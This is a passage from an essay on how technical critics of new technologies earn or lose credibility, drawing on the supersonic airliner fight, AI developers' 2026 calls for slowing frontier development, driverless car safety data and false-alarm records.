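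The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of the plan to let one pilot fly while the other rested, and published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot was as safe as two. The lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and a colleague woken in an emergency would need time to become alert. Nobody would be there to cross-check the instruments, and toilet breaks were also a problem. The agency turned to developing better cockpits that might eventually change that conclusion.

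The finding supports the unions on the burden of proof, though it does not show that flying this way would cause accidents. But the unions had made a very similar argument in the 1970s, when American pilots fought to keep a third crew member in the cockpit of smaller jets. They agreed to let a presidential task force settle the matter, and in 1981 it found that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely. Two-pilot jets became standard, and flying kept getting safer.

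The pilots had the same interest in both disputes but were right in only one, so their interest did not show who was right. It was a reason to ask for evidence from someone else, which a government body provided in both disputes.

### The supersonic airliner

Critics are also judged by the reputations of their allies, and the fight over the American supersonic transport (SST) involved unusually varied alliances. The fullest account is *The Supersonic Transport*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974).

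President Kennedy committed the government to building a supersonic airliner in 1963. He told Congress that the project might have to end if engineers could not solve its technical problems, it could not cover its costs, or its sonic booms disturbed the public too much. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave along its whole route, which people hear as an explosion across a strip of ground tens of miles wide. In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. Boeing's design then more than doubled in weight, which made the expected boom worse.

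President Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic transport when he took office in 1969. The one by officials was highly unfavorable, and the other, by a panel of outside experts led by Garwin, recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead with the project that September and kept Garwin's report secret. *Advising or Legitimizing* quotes a letter in which his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, told a congressman it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that the report was highly critical. DuBridge had advised against the project a year earlier, and when asked about his change of mind, he said, "Congressman, I am a soldier."

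Several committees invited Garwin to testify after DuBridge mentioned the report in public; he had not volunteered. His most quoted line was that one SST would make as much noise at takeoff as 50 jumbo jets. The comparison is correct for sound energy. On the scale engineers use for aircraft noise, the SST's figure was 125 and the jumbo's limit was 108, and a gap of 17 decibels means 50 times the energy. But people hear each 10-decibel increase as roughly a doubling of loudness, so the SST would have sounded about three times as loud as one jumbo.

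William Shurcliff had started earlier and with less standing. A physicist at a Harvard and MIT particle accelerator, he founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 with the biologist John Edsall. The Harvard Crimson reported that year that he was cautious with the press and unsure how the public would see a scientist who opposed apparent progress. Working from public documents in his spare time, he sent accurate press releases to some 200 newspapers and drew "bang zone" maps of the areas under the flight paths. The league grew to about 4,000 members and paid for most of the campaign.

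Others could check his numbers, and some changed when they did. He used claims paid after military test flights to calculate that booms caused about $600 of damage for every million times a person heard one. Primack and von Hippel used this rate to estimate that 400 SSTs flying over the country would do about $3 billion of damage a year. The National Bureau of Standards used the same payments but counted everyone in the surrounding metropolitan areas, which cut the rate to $222 and would bring the total to about $1 billion. Even after this large correction, the estimated damage was still a strong objection.

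The movement widened in 1970, the year of the first Earth Day. Friends of the Earth helped Shurcliff publish a paperback that sold more than 100,000 copies. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had grown disenchanted with the project while at the Department of Transportation, brought the environmental groups together in the Coalition Against the SST. The coalition helped persuade fifteen prominent economists, from the free-market advocate Milton Friedman to the liberal John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements opposing the airplane on economic grounds.

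Opponents attacked the critics for their associates. Senator Barry Goldwater compared their methods to Hitler's "big lie" and said that some of the same people had used the same scare tactics against the hydrogen bomb and a dam in the Grand Canyon. When the atmospheric physicist James McDonald told Congress in March 1971 that water vapor from the exhaust could thin the ozone layer and cause skin cancers, supporters of the SST ridiculed him for his well-known interest in unidentified flying objects. That interest had no bearing on his ozone claim, but congressmen found it easier to understand than the chemistry. Later research suggested that he had probably overrated water vapor and that nitrogen oxides, also in the exhaust, were the greater threat.

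### Expertise or numbers

Congress had much of the experts' case before it turned against the program. Representative Henry Reuss got the officials' review released in the autumn of 1969 and, according to American Heritage, called it a "resounding nonendorsement." Congress still approved the program's funding that year by about the same wide margin as before. The House approved it by only 176 to 172 in the spring of 1970, the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41 that December, and both houses ended the program in March 1971.

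The experts' conclusions had hardly changed in the meantime, but more voters now cared, and it was an election year. The two senators from Washington State, Boeing's home, had always won by trading favors with their colleagues. An aide to one of them said afterwards that this works only when "it isn't a glaring national issue."

Experts still mattered because senators who changed their votes needed a respectable reason, and lobbyists gave them arguments that Garwin, Moss and others had made in hearings. Noise maps of the senators' own cities gave them another reason. Primack and von Hippel think testimony about the airplane's poor economics clinched the decision in a year of tight budgets. In *The Great Boomdoggle*, the historian David Suisman instead calls the sonic boom the key to victory. Both may be right about different years. Concern about the boom drew members to Shurcliff's group,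 but the administration had promised in 1969 that the SST would not fly faster than sound over the United States, so by the final votes the plane's cost was probably the stronger argument.

Congress seems to have listened once enough people were involved, and the experts helped shape what it heard. The citizens' coalition on reactors divided the work similarly, with sixty groups providing the standing and two men supplying the questions, but it addressed a hearing board, which did not need votes.

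### What radical allies do to moderates

Social scientists have tested whether extreme allies hurt a moderate group, though not with technical critics. In 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments in which people read about protests by left-wing and right-wing movements. Extreme actions, such as blocking highways or damaging property, consistently lowered support for the movement that used them.

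A radical group's tactics can increase support for a more moderate group in the same movement. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg published two experiments with 2,772 people about the animal rights and climate movements. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but some also read about a radical one. When the radicals used tactics such as property destruction, the moderates seemed less extreme and gained support. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

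A British field study suggests this happens outside the laboratory too. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after activists from the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became somewhat more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organization. The average change was only two or three percentage points, and the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests.

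These studies suggest that a colleague who calls for a total ban probably does a technical critic little harm. But the audience in them could easily tell the two groups apart, and an engineer who speaks at the radicals' rally, or whose name appears on their leaflet, loses that distinction. Like the advocacy experiments, the studies tested only the public. A licensing board might react differently on learning that an expert witness belongs to a coalition whose members block roads.

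### When developers ask for limits

In 2026 AI developers became critics of their own industry's pace, and opponents accused them of hiding a benefit behind the warning.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, has signatures from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to control the results. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development deliberately, but they do not ask any company to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes a policy specialist who had spoken to many of the signers and said they wanted the ability to pause development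 but did not want a pause.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reproduces a count from the first evening, when about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The percentages use staff numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic employees may worry more, since the company attracts people who do. They also risked less by signing, because their chief executive and several founders had signed. An unapproved signature at a company whose leaders had kept quiet would be better evidence of conviction.

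The executives went further that autumn. In September Amodei called for a slower pace, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), they include compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one, and government power to block training or releases.

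David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that a company bends regulation to its own advantage. He had made the charge before, accusing Anthropic of a strategy "based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing."

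Others share Sacks's suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains how rules could help the leading companies, which already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and developers who publish their models do not. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks also argued in September that companies that wanted to slow down did not need Washington's permission.

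The letter had already answered that last point by arguing that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, because less careful rivals would overtake it. This answer is coherent, but a company that never intended to slow down could also give it.

Other commentators took the companies at their word. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, read the calls for regulation as an admission that the builders do not trust themselves. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted that column and added that perhaps the companies just wanted to block new competitors.

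People rightly give more weight to a warning when the speaker gives something up by making it, so the dispute is over how much a company gives up by calling for regulation. If 90 percent of sincerely worried companies would call for it, and so would 60 percent of companies merely seeking an advantage, a listener who began with even odds should raise the chance of sincerity only from 50 to 60 percent. If 40 percent of the sincere companies would delay a profitable model on their own, and only 5 percent of the others would, seeing a company do so should raise the chance from 50 to about 89 percent. These numbers are made up, but the difference between the two cases explains why an executive's essay persuades so few people who didn't already agree.

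A sincere company can also benefit from its own proposal, so legislators would do better to examine the provisions than the motives. Audits and certification cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, which supports Sacks's complaint, but a law can address this by exempting small developers. The waiting period seems to have the opposite effect, because it delays the company with the most useful models and gives rivals time to catch up. Anthropic would lose more from that provision than most start-ups, unless the rule kept all companies in their current order.

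Sacks has interests too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, some of which might prefer fewer rules. He could still be right about start-ups despite those investments, as Amodei could be right about the danger despite Anthropic's share price.

### What to disclose

Most disclosure forms ask about employers, shares, fees and research funding. A technical critic should add any involvement in a competing product, any petition they have signed or verdict they have published on the product under discussion, and any campaign they belong to. They should also say how getting what they ask for would affect them, because opponents will ask. A pilot can say that union members would keep their jobs. An Anthropic employee who supports a waiting period can say that they own shares and are not sure whether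 the rule would raise or lower the price.

Disclosing an interest does not remove bias and can make it worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who were paid more when the guesses were too high exaggerated more if they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A critic with an interest should therefore give opponents evidence they can check without trusting the critic, as O'Dowd could have done by having a neutral laboratory run his test.

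Critics also need to be open about where they differ from their allies, and *Pacing the Frontier* offers a usable model. Its joint text makes one limited request, and signers add any further views under their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was locked in a "deadly race," while John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Neither had to endorse the other's comment. The fifteen economists could likewise agree that the SST was a bad investment without agreeing about anything else.

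Alliances work only if critics are willing to contradict their allies. When a coalition partner exaggerates, opponents will ask the most credible member whether the claim is true, and that person must be ready to say no. Tamplin did much the same in 1969 when he corrected Sternglass on fallout. Shurcliff's league could have survived losing its worst estimate of sonic-boom damage, since even the lower one was enormous. Before joining a coalition, a critic should find out whether the group would accept being corrected in public, and testify separately if it would not.

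## Answering the charge that delay costs lives

The harm from delay is hard to see. A patient killed by a bad drug can be identified, and the family may sue, but a patient who would have lived if a good drug had arrived a year earlier looks like anyone else who died of the disease. Officials therefore get more blame for approving a dangerous product than for holding back a useful one. Freethink's *Technophobia has a body count* says, "Opportunity cost is invisible," and accuses activists of counting only the harms they can see.

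### Drugs after 1962 and the coal that reactors replaced

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case that delay harms patients. The 1962 drug law, passed after thalidomide, required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs reaching Americans each year then fell by more than half. Peltzman calculated that patients lost far more from good drugs that came late or never came than they gained by avoiding useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

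Some of that fall had other causes. Introductions had been declining since before the law, and they also fell, though less steeply, in Britain, which had no such law at the time. Useless drugs were also a bigger problem than his estimate implied. The FDA reviewed some 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962 and judged about 30 percent of them ineffective. The law probably did delay good drugs, but the delay probably did less harm than Peltzman thought. His argument is also about a rule for every drug, and the harm from delay varies a lot from one drug to the next, with little harm done, for instance, by keeping thalidomide off the market.

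People quote a figure of 1.8 million lives saved by nuclear power. The Argument's *When environmentalists choose panic over progress* takes it from a 2013 study by the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, who estimated how many deaths from fossil fuel pollution reactors prevented between 1971 and 2009. Freethink credits all 1.8 million to American reactors, but the study covered the whole world. The Argument adds that Germany's nuclear phase-out led to over 1,100 extra deaths a year from dirtier air.

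These estimates depend on which fuel would have replaced the reactors. Kharecha and Hansen projected that nuclear power could prevent another 420,000 deaths by mid-century if it displaced gas, and about 7 million if it displaced coal. Blaming critics for the deaths also requires showing that they stopped reactors from being built, and slowing demand and soaring costs did much to end reactor orders in the United States. A critic who asked for better emergency cooling bears little responsibility, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, which asked in 1975 for a drastic cut in construction, bears more. Hans Bethe had complained that such critics lacked perspective on the alternatives, and later research on air pollution supports him.

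### RAND's model of driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra of RAND, who had co-written the study of how far driverless cars must drive to demonstrate their safety, published the best-known calculation of this kind with David Groves. Their model, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), computes road deaths each year with and without the cars. The user chooses all the inputs, including when the cars arrive, how quickly they spread, how safe they are at first and later, and how much people drive.

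RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares lives saved by 2070 in two of the 500 futures RAND modeled. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and account for 80 percent of American driving after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040, and buyers adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives.

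The share of deaths that self-driving cars prevent is roughly the share of miles they drive multiplied by how much safer they are. Cars that are 10 percent safer and drive 1 percent of the miles prevent 0.1 percent of deaths, or 37 out of 37,000. Cars that are 90 percent safer and drive 80 percent of the miles prevent 72 percent. Nearly all the benefit of an early launch therefore comes decades later, because the cars start spreading and improving sooner.

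Kalra and Groves assume that driverless cars need wide use to improve. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, concedes that waiting might cause no extra deaths if the cars could quickly become much safer without wide use, but calls that implausible. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, has since come close to achieving it. Its cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and it runs about 4,500 of them in a country with 285 million vehicles. Because those cars learned on public streets, Waymo's experience supports a limited release more than keeping the cars on a test track.

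The model also leaves out the possibility that an early crash turns the public against the cars. Kalra raised this herself, saying a backlash "could grind the industry to a halt." She thought the best launch date lay between the two scenarios. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, but anyone can change the model's inputs and rerun it, so readers can test the results without relying on her impartiality.

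Waymo cites the RAND study when asked why it doesn't wait until its technology is perfect. But the study estimated the lives lost by waiting twenty years, and most of the critics Waymo has faced wanted a shorter delay.

### San Francisco in 2023

In the summer of 2023, Waymo and Cruise asked the California Public Utilities Commission for permission to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Cruise ran full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Humans are terrible drivers."

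By August that year, the city's fire department had logged 55 incidents in which robotaxis blocked fire engines, drove into emergency scenes or otherwise got in the way. The fire chief said the cars were not ready for prime time. City transport officials wanted the companies, rather than being banned, to expand in steps and report more data as they went.

The companies could easily check the log because each entry described a particular event. But the log gave no rate, and nobody could say how often human drivers obstructed fire crews. The companies' case also lacked a baseline. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise, conceded that the state did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he believed in their potential. On August 10 the commission approved the expansion three to one.

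A week later Cruise cars had two serious crashes within hours, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the company to halve its fleet (Lee, *Are self-driving cars already safer than human drivers?*, 2023). On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise later admitted to filing a false federal report. General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024 (Zipper, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, 2026).

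The fire department's log had no entries about a car failing to recognize that a person was underneath it, as happened in the October crash. The city's remedy would still have helped, since fewer Cruise cars would have been on the street while the company found the faults.

That remedy would have slowed Waymo too, and later data allow a rough estimate of the resulting harm. Waymo drove 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2024. If slower expansion had halved its driving for six months at that pace, people would have driven about 3.4 million of those miles themselves. Based on Waymo's current figures for the city, that would have meant about 20 more crashes with injuries, one of them serious. The officials could not have made this estimate in August 2023, because Waymo did not publish its first large comparison with human drivers until that December.

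### What the Waymo data show

Until June 2025, federal rules made driverless car companies report even trivial contact, while human drivers often fail to report real crashes, so raw counts from those years make the cars look worse than they are. The best independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. It reduced 1,692 federal crash records to 736 usable incidents by removing duplicates, incidents on private roads and events that weren't crashes. The researchers then read each account and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22 percent of them.

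| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, to the end of 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Human comparison | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | Police-reported crashes in the same counties, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most |
| Crashes people would report | 68% fewer | Not among its headline results |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
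| Crashes with serious injury or death | Not calculated | 95% fewer |

Waymo's and IIHS's findings on injuries agree closely, although Waymo has an interest in the result and IIHS does not. Waymo's figure for serious crashes compares about 3 crashes with the roughly 58 human drivers would have had. The sample is small, but luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The advantage varies by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

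Some critics object to comparing new cars full of safety equipment with old cars driven by drunk teenagers. An insurance study that Waymo cites partly addresses this objection. Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than cars built from 2018 to 2021, though the insurer Swiss Re ran the study in collaboration with the company. The comparison with professional drivers is less settled. The group Impact NYC claimed in 2026 that Waymo had a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire cars, and the newsletter writer Andrew Miller called the claim wrong. Waymo says no public data exist for a proper comparison with taxis.

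Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an essay by a neurosurgeon who argues that results like these make expansion a public health imperative. It also includes a reply from a researcher who finds it odd that testing continues, since a drug trial with so many deaths would have stopped. That reply is weak because trial monitors compare deaths among patients who take the drug with deaths among those who don't, and they also stop trials early when the drug works so well that withholding it would be wrong.

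### The failures of 2025 and 2026

Crash rates leave out dangerous behavior that has not yet hurt anyone. By December 2025 the Austin school district had recorded at least 19 Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo recalled its software that month, but Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* reports that the violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry in January, according to School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026). A district police official said that 98 percent of human drivers ticketed once for passing a stopped bus never got a second ticket, whereas Waymo's software kept repeating the mistake.

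The same month, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle, that its car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14.

Freeways have caused Waymo the most trouble with regulators. In June 2026 the company recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after several drove into closed construction zones, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The recall evidently didn't solve the problem, because in November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety," according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The DMV cited three cars that had entered construction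 zones near Burlingame and one that tried to pass a police cruiser that was slowing traffic. The resulting recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault.

Waymo could not use its safety record to answer the DMV because the published comparison covers only surface streets. The company says it has not driven enough freeway miles to make a comparison for freeways.

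### Philip Koopman

Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. In July 2023 he told Congress that the technology would take 5 years to mature, or perhaps 25, and that companies had strong incentives to cut corners (Koopman, 2023, *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*). Within three months, Cruise's conduct confirmed his warning about incentives. His timetable looks too pessimistic for Waymo, at least on city streets in mild weather.

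He has not changed his position on deaths. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, he says Waymo will have to drive a billion miles before anyone can judge its death rate. That number is reasonable, because American drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance, and five or fewer from a fleet would be hard to explain by chance. Waymo also says it has driven too few miles to assess deaths separately, and it has backed away from a claim that it was already reducing them.

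Koopman's main argument no longer depends on whether driverless cars are safer on average. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he asks readers to imagine that the cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a car running a red light. Few people would call that acceptable. He concludes that reducing overall harm is only the minimum requirement, and that the cars must also meet other conditions, such as obeying traffic law and not shifting risk onto pedestrians.

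Waymo's figures are reassuring about pedestrians. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against about 93 expected from human drivers. The failures involving school buses and closed freeway lanes are the kind of repeated, identifiable failure he has in mind. He also thinks the company's comparison with an attentive driver starts too late, when danger comes into view, because a careful person might already have slowed down near a school.

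A developer could fairly complain that Koopman lists eight conditions and would block deployment if any one were unmet. Several have no numerical threshold, and one, that the cars should not draw riders away from mass transit, is beyond what engineers can fix. But he had already argued in a 2022 book that average safety was not enough, so he did not invent the extra conditions to get around good data. He also says that once the cars meet all the conditions, deployment should not wait for perfection.

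### Missy Cummings

Cummings, whose impartiality Tesla's supporters had disputed, made a bolder claim about crash rates. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports that she put Waymo at about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, against 224 for human drivers and nearly 1,400 for Uber and Lyft drivers. She said Waymo was "at best" on par with the Uber and Lyft drivers, whom she considered four to six times as dangerous as average.

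The IIHS study contradicts this, and much of the difference seems to come from what each side counted. Teoh and colleagues judged that people would have reported only about a fifth of Waymo's incidents to the police, which would cut Waymo's figure from 1,000 to roughly 200. The human figure of 224 also appears to count crashes, while Waymo's counts vehicles. Nationally, there are about 1.8 crashed vehicles per police-reported crash, so the matching human figure would be nearer 400. With these rough corrections, Waymo's rate is about half the human one.

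Her technical diagnosis held up better. Nearly half the crashes she studied involved a driverless car struck from behind, about twice the share for human drivers, and she blamed sudden braking for objects that weren't there. Federal regulators were investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, for the same problem. Rear-end collisions do make up a large share of Waymo's crashes, but this is less alarming than it sounds. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they did human-driven ones. The share is large because Waymo's other crashes fell even more.

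Cummings had warned that her comparison of crash rates was not statistically significant, so it is odd that she then quoted one rate as a multiple of the other. By 2026 her criticism was more specific. The Verge reports that she suggested the school bus failures may stem from Waymo's move toward end-to-end learning, in which a single trained network replaces separate programs that could be checked individually. Only Waymo could test that claim against its software.

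### What a six-month delay costs

Suppose Waymo wants to double its driving from the 4 million miles a week it reported in early 2026, and a regulator makes it wait six months for more tests. During the delay, people drive 104 million miles that Waymo's driverless cars would have driven.

Americans have about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause about 1.14 deaths over that distance. Nobody knows how many of those deaths Waymo would prevent. If it would prevent 80 percent, in line with its record on injuries, the delay would result in 0.9 more deaths. Based on Waymo's figures, it would result in about 21 more crashes with serious injury or death.

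The expected number of lives saved by the delay is the chance that the cars have a deadly defect, multiplied by the chance that the tests would find it and by the number of people it would kill before the company found it on the road. The defect figures in this table are invented.

| Assumptions | Lives lost by waiting | Lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a defect, 50% chance the tests find it, 6 deaths | 0.9 | 0.3 |
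| 30% chance of a defect, 90% chance the tests find it, 6 deaths | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| As in the first row, but a faulty update affects the whole fleet and kills 40 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| As in the first row, but the cars are only 10% safer than people | 0.1 | 0.3 |

This delay can lead to at most 1.14 additional deaths, because the cars can't prevent more deaths than human drivers would have caused. The number of lives saved by waiting can vary twentyfold or more, so whether the delay saves lives overall depends on the critic's own estimates. A critic who can't say what the defect might be, or how the tests would find it, has no answer to the charge. The last row also shows that holding back cars that are barely safer than human drivers leads to very few additional deaths in the short run.

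Supporters of early deployment will say that this leaves out future deaths. If a six-month wait delayed the whole spread of driverless cars by six months, the loss would equal half a year of the savings at the end of RAND's period. With 72 percent of 37,000 annual deaths avoided, that is about 13,000 lives. Whether the wait delays the whole spread matters more to the estimate than all the other inputs together. Delaying one company's expansion seems unlikely to do so, because there are only a few thousand American robotaxis, and carmakers, buyers and prices will largely set the pace.

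The same reasoning can favor waiting. If a terrible crash would set the industry back three years, the loss would be six times that of a six-month delay. The delay would then be worthwhile if it made such a crash at least 17 percentage points less likely. Cruise's collapse shows that a company can suffer such a setback, though Waymo kept growing afterwards.

### Which replies held up

The critics who came out best asked for concessions that required little sacrifice. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running until it had fixed the fault. Waymo refused and pointed to its safety record. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman accused the company of putting operations ahead of safety. The district could also have estimated the harm its request would cause. On Waymo's figures for Austin, every million miles driven by people instead of Waymo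 leads to about three more crashes with injuries, and every six million miles leads to one more serious crash. A few weeks of restricted hours would have led to some injuries, which the district could have weighed against the chance of a Waymo car hitting a child.

The DMV's freeway ban had the same advantage, because it left Waymo operating on the streets where the evidence in its favor is strongest. San Francisco's officials have since made their 2023 request more precise. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* proposes five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full commercial service, with limits on fleet size, area, hours and weather that loosen as a company meets performance targets. A company would know in advance what it had to do to get each restriction lifted, which the 2023 dispute never settled.

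Changing position as the data improved also worked better for critics than disputing the average safety figures. Ann Carlson, who ran NHTSA under President Biden, calls Waymo's data impressive but still doubts the biggest claims, because the fleet is tiny compared with the number of cars on the road. IIHS accepted that the cars are safer on a limited scale and asked for better data before a large expansion. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Requiring the others to do the same would not delay any company's cars.

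## Keeping a record of warnings, right and wrong

People who cannot check a critic's new warning will look at how the old ones turned out. Listeners will judge what Koopman says next partly by his remark that driverless cars might need another 25 years, and what Cummings says next partly by her figure of 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles.

Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence of the harm false alarms do. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that, other things being equal, American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. The effect may depend on whether people notice the false alarms. In 2019 Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, who thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The local rate of false alarms did not predict whether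 they took shelter. A technical critic can't count on false alarms going unnoticed, because the developer has every reason to track them.

### What ten harmless launches prove

If a critic warns that ten unrelated products each have a 10 percent chance of causing serious harm, and all ten estimates are correct, there is still a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none of them causes serious harm. Opponents will then say the critic was wrong ten times, even though every estimate was correct.

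The same record counts heavily against the critic if the warnings were confident. The table assumes a listener who initially gives equal odds to the critic's probabilities being correct and to all the products being harmless.

| Chance of harm the critic gave each time | Chance that all ten launches are harmless if the critic is right | Listener's belief in the critic after one harmless launch | After ten |
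|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 47% | 26% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1 in 10 billion | 9% | Practically zero |

If a launch turns out to be harmless, a critic who put the chance of harm at 10 percent should lose little credibility, while one who put it at 90 should lose a lot. Listeners have to guess the number when a critic doesn't give one, and "this will kill people" sounds much closer to 90 percent than to 10.

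The arithmetic is valid only if the warnings are independent. If all ten rest on one theory about how such products fail, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and ten harmless launches give a listener little more evidence than one or two would. The arithmetic also fails if people acted on the warnings. Programmers spent much of the 1990s correcting software that stored years as two digits, and when little went wrong on January 1, 2000, many people decided that the fear had been hysterical. A critic whose warning was acted on can still show what the fix prevented, for example by running an uncorrected program with the date set forward.

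Warnings about very small risks are harder to check. By the rule of three, a claimed risk of 1 percent per launch looks doubtful only after about 300 harmless launches in a row, and few critics will see that many in their lifetimes. Their record therefore has to include predictions about events that happen more often than the disaster.

### David Graham and Vioxx

Graham's complaint about the FDA's 95 percent rule came from a study of Vioxx. In November 2000 a trial by its maker, Merck, reported five times as many heart attacks among patients on a high dose of Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck said that naproxen protected the heart. Graham and researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a health care organization with over six million members in California, then examined the records of about 1.4 million patients.

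The work took nearly three years. By August 2004 Graham and his colleagues had found that patients on high-dose Vioxx were 3.7 times as likely to have a heart attack or sudden cardiac death as patients on Celebrex, its main competitor. Patients on lower doses of Vioxx were 1.5 times as likely as those on Celebrex. Graham prepared a conference poster concluding that doctors should not prescribe the high dose.

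Graham testified that managers pressed him to change that conclusion and threatened to keep him from presenting the work. The director of the office that approves new drugs suggested in an email that he change the conclusion because the agency was "not contemplating" a warning. A senior manager in Graham's own office called the study "a scientific rumor" on September 22, eight days before Merck withdrew Vioxx.

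Merck withdrew Vioxx because its own placebo-controlled trial had found about twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug. This supports Graham's warning more strongly than if his study had caused the withdrawal, because other people had reached the same conclusion by a more reliable method.

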